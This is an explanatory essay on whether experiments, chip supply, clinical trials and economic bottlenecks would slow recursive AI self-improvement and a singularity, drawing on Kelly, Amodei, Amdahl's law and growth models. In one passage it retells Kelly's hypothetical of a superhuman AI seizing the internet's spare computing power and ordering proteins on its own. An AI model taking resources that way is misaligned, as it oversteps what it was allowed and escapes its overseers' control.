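# Could the physical world slow the path to an AI singularity? Real-world problems, self-improving AI and the dispute over timelines

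## What is a singularity, and how might AI bring one about?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines that improve machines drive technology forward too fast for people to follow or predict. In the usual scenario, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If progress keeps getting faster through many rounds, the result is an intelligence explosion. The end point is superintelligence, which is AI that is better than the best human experts in practically every field.

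Some researchers expect superintelligence within a few years. Others doubt it because, in their view, useful knowledge comes largely from acting in the world, and faster thinking does not speed up a drug trial or a chip factory. The strength of this objection depends on what exactly the physical world slows down, and people on both sides are often vague about this.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided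 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's short argument leaves much unstated. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it relies on a chain of systems, each building a successor more capable than itself, including at AI research. Good's wording also treats designing a machine as entirely a matter of thinking, though much of engineering consists of building things and finding out how they fail.

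The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized "singularity" as the name for what would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had talked of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but he apparently meant ordinary progress, whereas greater-than-human intelligence was central to Vinge's idea. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030.

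Vinge also gave a reason to expect such rapid change. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because evolution has to try out each variation on living creatures. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can ask "what if?" in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such mental simulations at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. The analogy assumes that the simulations are accurate enough to rely on, and people made theirs accurate partly by checking them against the physical world.

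Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil relied more on long exponential trends, above all in computing, than on Good's single remarkable machine, and he expected people to merge with their technology. His date for the singularity, about 2045, rests largely on extrapolated hardware trends, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The first chapter also imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom one calendar year would be like a millennium. The comparison is reasonable for their thinking time, but a test of how a material ages over a year would still take them a calendar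 year, which would feel like a millennium.

### The mathematical sense and the loose one

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows beyond every limit. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero. If x is the time remaining until a fixed date, 1/x passes every finite level before that date.

A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every ten years, is still finite on any future date. A mathematical singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time, requires the doublings themselves to speed up quickly enough. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16, the next 8 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

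A famous forecast of this type reached its date in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may overcome its problems better and grow faster still. The curve they fitted was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

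where N is the number of people and τ the number of years left until late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Since the exponent is almost exactly one, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works through what that implies: a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

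The population is in fact about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the equation was more serious. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that they then became less accurate because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility the equation had no term for.

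This does not refute singularities in general, because the idea doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone who models intelligence explosions believes that a real quantity will do so. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before the date when it predicts infinity. But they claim that it might fit well until then, and capability could rise enormously in that time, even if the time is short. The important questions about any such curve are therefore what stops it and how high it has climbed by that point.

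Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the surface past which an outside observer can hardly see. He does not use the word in its mathematical sense, and he calls discussions of infinity irrelevant. Most people who argue about a coming singularity mean something similar, a period of change too fast to follow, whether or not the equations reach infinity.

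### One round of the loop

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, which companies train on large clusters of specialised chips. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing and other data. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Many systems now work as AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a computer, a laboratory or a robot.

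A round of improvement starts with a proposed change. Agents, or people working with agents, might suggest adjusting the network's structure, cleaning the training data or speeding up a piece of code. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as mostly a grinding pursuit of small gains that add up, and much of the work is writing software.

Next, the agents try out the change by writing the code, running an experiment (usually on a small model, because a full-sized one costs too much) and reading the results. Experiments compete for chips because they run on physical computers, and a laboratory has a limited number of them. The changes that work go into the training of a successor, a run that can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. Researchers then test the new system by running benchmarks, looking for dangerous behaviour and letting colleagues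 use it for real work.

Finally, the company puts the successor to work. Deployment usually means using AI outside the laboratory that built it, which brings in money and information about what fails. For recursive self-improvement, it matters more that the successor takes over the research inside the laboratory from its predecessor and starts proposing its own changes. The generation time is the time from one system to its improved successor.

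Agents are much better at some parts of this loop than at others. *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correctness. This task is well specified because the goal is clear and anyone can check the result quickly and easily. Deciding which line of research deserves the next month of computing time is more open-ended. The goal is partly unclear, and success may become apparent only late or be a matter of people's judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

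Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that nobody has reached that stage. Ord applies it to everything from slight assistance to complete automation. The wider definition is more convenient because it treats the loop as already running, so one can ask how fast it runs. It also includes loops that never lead to an intelligence explosion. AI research may have diminishing returns, with each improvement taking more effort than the last. In that case, better agents might only keep progress at its old pace.

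### Better software, better chips, more chips

That round took the supply of chips as given. Forethought, the research group that published Ord's paper, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves. The loops differ greatly in how much of the physical world they involve.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and training methods. A software-only explosion is an intelligence explosion produced by this loop alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It needs only existing chips, the electricity to run them, and the hours or weeks that experiments and training runs take, so it doesn't have to wait for new construction or hardware deliveries.

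In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more computation for the same money or energy. Much of the designing happens in simulation, but a plant then takes months to build the chip on silicon, layer by layer. Engineers test the first samples and correct the faults before the plant produces the chip in volume and technicians install it in data centres. Existing plants can often make a new design, so the loop can continue without new factories, but a better manufacturing process usually requires new machinery.

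In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips, along with the factories, precision machines, purified materials, power stations and transmission lines needed to produce them. This loop is the slowest to get going, but it may also have the most room to grow. There must be a limit to how much better software can get out of a given number of chips, while the number of chips could increase enormously.

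The loops can run at the same time and reinforce each other. The need for concrete, mines and machine tools is a strong objection to the chip-production loop but a very weak one to the software loop. The case for expecting superintelligence soon therefore depends heavily on how far software can improve before hardware limits it.

### Three claims that sound like one

When someone says that the real world will slow AI down, they may mean any of the following:

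1. The physical world slows AI research itself. Better AI needs chips, power and long experiments, and perhaps also real-world feedback, which is information about success or failure that comes only from acting in the world: an experiment, a sale, a crash.
2. The physical world slows AI's mastery of other fields. An AI that is superb at improving AI might still have to wait for cell cultures, telescopes or prototypes before it could surpass the best biologists, astronomers or engineers.
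3. The physical world slows the effects on the economy. Even an AI that had mastered every field would meet factories that take years to build, regulators with fixed procedures and customers with habits.

Anthropic comes close to accepting the claim about the economy while rejecting the claim about AI research. In the most dramatic of its scenarios, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of AI development depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find efficiencies. Yet bottlenecks still set the pace that most people experience in daily life. The company writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward from its constitutional date.

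In Anthropic's scenario, AI research still depends on physical computing power, but it doesn't have to wait for clinics, elections or any factories except those that supply its chips. Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, is already a small example of AI moving faster than the work that depends on it. In the project's first weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the hard part of the defenders' job became patching them fast enough.

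AI research could also speed up without other fields keeping pace. Hyperdimensional predicts that AI companies will soon automate much of their own research, but raises the possibility that robots capable of all physical labour would need large amounts of data on human perception, which automated AI researchers could not collect. Robotics would then lag behind AI research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, rejects all three claims, at least as reasons to expect a long delay. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that automated AI research will yield superintelligence, which will solve robotics and make great leaps in other sciences within years, and that an industrial explosion will follow. He concedes that experiments need scarce computing power and that algorithmic progress may get harder, but does not think any such bottleneck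 would definitely slow things down. If this order is right, superintelligence will arrive before the economy looks very different, so slow economic growth would be poor evidence that it is far away.

Conversely, AI research could stall while its economic effects kept growing, because businesses had barely begun to use existing systems. Anthropic includes this among its scenarios and lists chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the possible causes of the stall, but considers the outcome unlikely. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when a particular AI milestone will arrive, is therefore of little use until you know whether the milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, mastery of every science or a transformed economy.

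The three claims affect one another. If customers adopt AI slowly, companies may struggle to pay for the next data centre, so a slow economy could hold back research. Slow adoption would also hold back research if agents could learn some essential skill only from deployment. Someone who expects explosive research in a slow-moving economy therefore has to believe that investors will pay for data centres before the revenue arrives, and that agents can learn most of what they need without deployment.

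## Can thinking alone solve problems in the physical world?

*Thinkism*, a blog essay from late 2008 by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, is a vivid early statement of the claim that the physical world would slow AI's mastery of other fields. Kelly accepted the idea of a machine smarter than people and thought one might well exist before 2045, but he objected to what other people expected it to do the day after it arrived.

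### Kelly's argument

Kelly quotes a scenario from believers in the singularity in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs all the spare computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape of a newly invented protein. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins on request, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a microscopic, sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

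Kelly himself expected "not much" to happen the next day. In his view, the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He found a revealing claim in the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity* that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly calls the belief that enough thought can solve any problem "thinkism".

Kelly rejects the idea that thinking alone can solve physical problems, first because the data needed often don't exist yet. A superintelligence could read everything ever published about cells and still not know how they age, because nobody has done the experiments that would settle it. Kelly similarly argues that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new. Even the right experiments take time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, and a study of living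 organisms takes days, months or years to give a result. A computer simulation can run much faster than a real cell, but researchers have to check it against real cells before they can trust it, and those checks can't go faster than the cells do.

This argument is good against an instant transformation but weaker against a rapid one. Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps by a lot, but he concludes that the singularity is an illusion that will always be near and never arrive. Whether that follows depends on how many experiments have to be done one after another, which he doesn't estimate. If each experiment takes a month, a discovery that needs six in a row takes half a year, and one that needs six hundred takes fifty years.

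### Would a better mind need fewer experiments?

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, addresses that missing number. It points to inventions that came long after people had everything they needed to make them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Scientists today may also have measurements whose meaning they have missed. The post suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

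The post also cites a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. But the participants must have seen Napoleon's portrait before, along with many thousands of other faces, so they were drawing on far more data than the picture contained. Einstein's special relativity is a better example of what thinking can achieve. It came largely from rethinking what physicists already knew, which counts against Kelly's remark about the collider.

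*Think Twice* also lists four ways to improve on how humans run experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones to begin with. In 2013, one robotic system was already testing 1,536 compounds at a time, using only 23 billionths of a litre of each. Better instruments would help too, because a sensitive enough sensor might need only ten cells for a measurement that requires a million with a cruder one.

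Running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any one of them, though, and it helps little when each result determines what to try next. Five three-month animal studies that have to follow one another take fifteen months, however many laboratories are free. The post suggests that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds, but this could apply only to things it can already simulate reliably, and the post concedes that physical experiments have to verify the models first. Robots are also still limited in the experiments they can run. In September 2026 Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quoted the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who has built fully virtual automated laboratories. Zou thinks real-world automation still covers few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and becomes much harder once animals are involved.

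Cleverness may also save fewer experiments in biology than in other fields. *The Anti-Singularity*, a forum post, points out that evolution built organisms by piling up whatever worked, so there may be no compact theory for a superintelligence to find, only a vast number of details to work out by trial and error. One commenter replied that an AI could still do the trial and error faster than people and around the clock, and would reach the same place more slowly. That seems logically right to me, but it leaves open whether "more slowly" means years or generations.

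### Decades of biology in a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked in biology. He accepts most of Kelly's premises but reaches a very different conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would achieve in its first five to ten years. He thinks it would run into limits, such as the time it takes to build hardware or do biological experiments, but he also finds it implausible that so much intelligence would add very little.

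Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns, which are what you gain from adding a bit more of one ingredient while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. For AI, the question is what limits the gains from more intelligence. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists Amodei's five limiting factors: experiments take real time, some problems need new data, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics are fixed. Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. For example, biologists might learn to do in a dish what now takes a live animal, or find a way to make clinical trials cheaper.

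Amodei bases his forecast on the view that more than half of progress in biology arguably comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that success depends more on skill than on a long random search. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a hundred years' progress into one, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and scientists have to repeat and revise them a minimum number of times.

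One of Amodei's main examples, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, supports his argument less well than it seems to. CRISPR comes from the immune system of bacteria, and Amodei writes that it took people 25 years to repurpose something they had known about since the 1980s. But in the 1980s biologists had only noticed some odd repeating stretches of DNA, and they didn't know what these were for. A few researchers guessed their purpose in 2005 by comparing them with the DNA of viruses, and an experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed it in 2007. A superintelligence might have made the guess sooner, but only once someone had sequenced enough viruses. So the delay came partly from a failure to think and partly from missing data, and Amodei's tenfold speed-up depends on how much of the delay is usually a failure to think.

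### What happened with protein folding

AI did learn to predict how proteins fold, and long before 2045. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes from amino-acid sequences so accurately that many biologists considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

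AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, rather than by reasoning from the laws of physics. Researchers have deposited measured structures in this public archive since 1971. By 2020 it held well over a hundred thousand, and a single difficult structure could take a laboratory years to measure. Kelly was therefore right that the answer would take an enormous amount of data from the physical world, but his essay doesn't account for how much a better method could learn from existing data. AlphaFold has since predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could measure, and as Amodei notes, it did much better than decades of carefully designed physics modelling.

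The scenario that Kelly mocked needed newly invented proteins, and Anthropic has tried something similar. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which two Claude models had to design small proteins that would bind tightly to 15 target proteins, as many medicines do. The models ran specialised design programs for one or two days with almost no human help, and two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded at least once on 14 of the 15 targets.

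A typical protein design campaign has a hit rate of 10 to 15%, so it makes seven to ten proteins for each one that works. Claude's best set-up had a hit rate of 35%, so it needed about three. This is the kind of saving that *Think Twice* describes, although the comparison is rough because hit rates vary so much between targets. But nearly three quarters of the designs failed, and laboratory tests were needed to find out which. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to work. On a target that matters for treating inflammation, the less capable of the two models succeeded where the more capable one failed, and Anthropic isn't sure why. By contrast, the AI in Kelly's scenario gets a self-assembling machine right at the first attempt.

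Claude did in a day or two what has historically taken a specialist weeks or months, but laboratory testing still takes weeks.

However, some laboratory delays come from limits on people's time, which AI can relieve. In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw instrument files that a contract laboratory had recorded to check a compound's identity and purity. Such measurements take minutes, but the laboratory finished its report four days after the first one, partly because chemists analyse one molecule at a time and have other work to do. Claude produced its results and a written report within 25 minutes. The four days were mostly due to a shortage of human attention, whereas Kelly treats calendar time as a property of experiments.

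### From a molecule to a medicine

Anthropic itself stresses that a protein that binds tightly is only the start of a drug. Developers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it, and test that molecule in cells and animals before starting human trials. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety and dosage, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

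So far AI has mostly shortened the stages before human trials. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two systems that took hours to do reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that would typically take a team weeks or months. One of them, Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate for formal preclinical testing in about 18 months. The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, included 71 patients and lasted twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of about 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by about 20 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to show whether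 the drug works. Takeda reported by the end of 2025 that its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, had succeeded in phase 3. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed is debatable, since its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

Better drugs could also shorten the trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and only a huge study can tell such a small benefit from chance. Statistical theory supports his argument, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 after about nine months. Amodei thinks a radical transformation of medicine in 5 to 10 years is quite possible, given delays of around a year per drug, many drugs developed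 in parallel and only a few rounds of revision.

This works best for drugs whose benefits show up quickly. Testing a treatment for ageing takes decades unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, and confirming its reliability would also take long studies. Amodei recognises the problem and hopes that better animal models, cell models or simulations will allow faster cycles of testing. Hall reported that, as of September 2026, nothing like the recent acceleration in mathematics had reached drug discovery or experimental biology.

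### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If thinking gets faster and testing doesn't, untested ideas should pile up, and there is now some evidence that they do. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

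Scientists spend part of the time AI saves them on checking its work. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and try it in a living system. Gamble (2026) concludes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, that in the physical sciences checking the output often means doing the experiment itself.

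These are scientists' own estimates, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited respondents through online panels. The backlog is also hard to interpret because, as Codreanu told Gamble, the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A longer queue doesn't necessarily mean slower discovery, since a laboratory that can run fifty experiments a year may do better by picking them from a thousand ideas than from a hundred, if it can tell which are promising. About half of the respondents said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, which suggests that the extra choice doesn't always lead to bolder experiments.

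Scientists who use AI are nonetheless optimistic. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of those who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who signed up for such a plan are presumably more enthusiastic about AI than most academics. Reading and writing also made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

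DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, updates Kelly's argument by considering a world where AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects such a world to run short of instrument time, rare samples and trustworthy evidence. He accepts the objection that capable agents would also get better at choosing experiments and analysing results, but a model cannot produce a missing measurement by reasoning alone. Automated laboratories ease this limit where samples and procedures can be standardised, but help less in fields that depend on large facilities or unique observations.

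Mathematics is a natural comparison because both guessing and checking can be done entirely on a computer. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of results in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Even in mathematics, independent review has become a bottleneck. In biomedicine, Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so an AI that proposes a thousand hypotheses in an afternoon may wait months to learn much about any of them.

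For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much output in different fields would rise if AI took over every non-physical part of research while budgets stayed the same. According to Radar Digital's news report on the study, *Anthropic* (2026), output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With the AI of late 2026 in widespread use, the estimated gain is about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry. The real gap between fields may be wider, because the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, which affects laboratory sciences most.

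## Does the slowest step set the pace of the whole?

Chemistry gains less than mathematics in Anthropic's model because AI can take over only part of a chemist's work. Computer engineers have had a formula for this kind of situation since 1967, when Gene Amdahl of IBM argued that extra processors do nothing for the parts of a program that have to run in order. Suppose a share p of a project speeds up s times and the rest stays as it was. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then speeds up by a factor of

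1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of building, testing and waiting. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years. If AI does it a thousand times faster, the project takes six years plus a day and a half. The second AI is a hundred times faster than the first but saves less than five more months, and even faster thinking could save at most the remaining day and a half. Halving the time spent on building, testing and waiting would save three years.

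The result depends heavily on p. If the same ten years were 99% thinking, the thousandfold speed-up would shorten the project to about 40 days. Two people who agree on how fast AI thinks can therefore still expect very different timelines if they assume different values of p. Amdahl's law also takes the list of steps as given, so it doesn't account for an AI that shortens the list by needing fewer experiments.

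### How easily one input replaces another

Economists use a more general formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. It gives the output Y that a firm, or a whole economy, gets from two inputs X and Z:

Y = (a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here X is thinking and Z is laboratory work. The weight a, between zero and one, is the importance of X, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5 and thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to laboratory work, the firm will use only about 5% more thinking for each hour in the laboratory. If σ is zero, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels.

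At σ = 0.5 both outer and inner exponents equal −1, so the formula shrinks to Y = 1/(a/X + (1−a)/Z). With equal weights, one unit of each input gives one unit of output. Ten units of thinking raise output to 1.82. With unlimited thinking the first term disappears and output reaches 2, where it stays. Here is how much output grows at other elasticities, again with equal weights and a fixed amount of the second input:

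| Elasticity | 10 times the first input | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Replacing a with p, X with s and Z with 1 gives his formula exactly.

The table also shows why the word "bottleneck" can mislead. Any elasticity below one puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter to anyone alive when AI arrived. How much physical work would limit output therefore depends on how strongly it complements thinking, not just on whether it does.

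### From string quartets to weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a Beethoven string quartet still took as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' wages rise anyway, because otherwise musicians would leave for industries where productivity has grown. Concerts, teaching and nursing therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it can slow the growth of the whole economy.

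Suppose an economy makes two products that customers always want in equal quantities, and half the workers start out making each. Productivity doubles every ten years in one industry and never changes in the other. After fifty years the fast industry is 32 times as productive, but 97% of workers must be in the slow one to keep the quantities equal, and total output has not quite doubled. Over the next decade, the fast industry's productivity doubles again, but total output grows by only 1.5%.

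Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to AI, which they treat as the latest stage in at least two hundred years of automation. They wanted to explain how machines took over so many tasks during the twentieth century while growth rates and the share of income going to owners of capital stayed roughly constant. In their explanation, automation gives machines more tasks, but this is offset because those tasks become cheap and people spend a smaller part of their income on them. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. The same framework allows explosive growth if machines take over all the work, including the production of ideas.

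The economist William Nordhaus had already looked for such an explosion in the statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he reasoned that if information technology could easily replace other inputs, then as it got cheaper, its share of spending should rise, capital should take a growing share of national income, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of these signs were missing, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests would not detect a software-only explosion until its products had spread through the economy.

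Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has since developed the idea as "weak links". In 1986 a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the quality of the other parts made no difference. In a passage quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones also points out that an ordinary desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. People have not become 100 million times more productive as a result. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

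Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide the economy into tasks that either people or machines can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution well below one. From American data, they estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But most of the gain from automation came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only kept improving the machines they had, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

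They then run the model forward, with automation producing ideas and the ideas producing more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is late by Silicon Valley's standards but very early by those of economists. Even in that case, the explosion comes only when the last weak links have gone.

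The forecasts are less reliable than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic", and they label their numbers preliminary. Even their fast case extends the record of an industry in which people did most of the difficult thinking, and the data contain no precedent for an AI that could do any office job.

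### The argument of autumn 2026

People who work on AI tend to expect far faster growth. Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year, Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises planning for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer "probably not", at least for the next 10 to 15 years.

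They aren't sceptical about the technology, and they think the explosion in capabilities has already begun. Nor do they claim that growth theory forbids double digits. They show that a standard undergraduate model produces an explosion once machines replace labour, because nothing then stops capital from piling up productively. Their objection is that five assumptions have to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
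- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy the gains.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

The assumption about spending is Baumol's point again. If software becomes nearly free and people spend the savings on housing or on care from other people, the software industry's productivity gains will add less and less to GDP.

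Moll and Imas would already consider growth of 4 to 5% massive, since 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. At 16.6%, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Growth of that size appears in a model that Jones helped build for Anthropic, where he has worked since the end of June 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares three scenarios for 2030 without giving any of them a probability. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year, even though the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Almost none of this growth comes from faster discovery. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, partly because research in the model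 still depends on physical tasks and partly because new ideas take decades to accumulate.

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 draft review of Kurzweil's book, which had already sketched an answer to Moll and Imas's piece. The review describes two possible results of ever cheaper computing. Computers might do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade away. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another and bring each up to the computer industry's speed. His example of the second is communications, where productivity had grown at 4 or 5% a year for decades and then jumped to about 70% a year around 1990.

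For Quiggin, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If it is above one, spending on computing rises as computing gets cheaper, and the industry's share of the economy grows. If it is below one, that share shrinks. The share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. This elasticity differs from the elasticity of substitution, but in the formula above, either both exceed one or neither does. Quiggin also gave a reason why the elasticity of demand might stay close to one. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy can require multiplying the computing power used.

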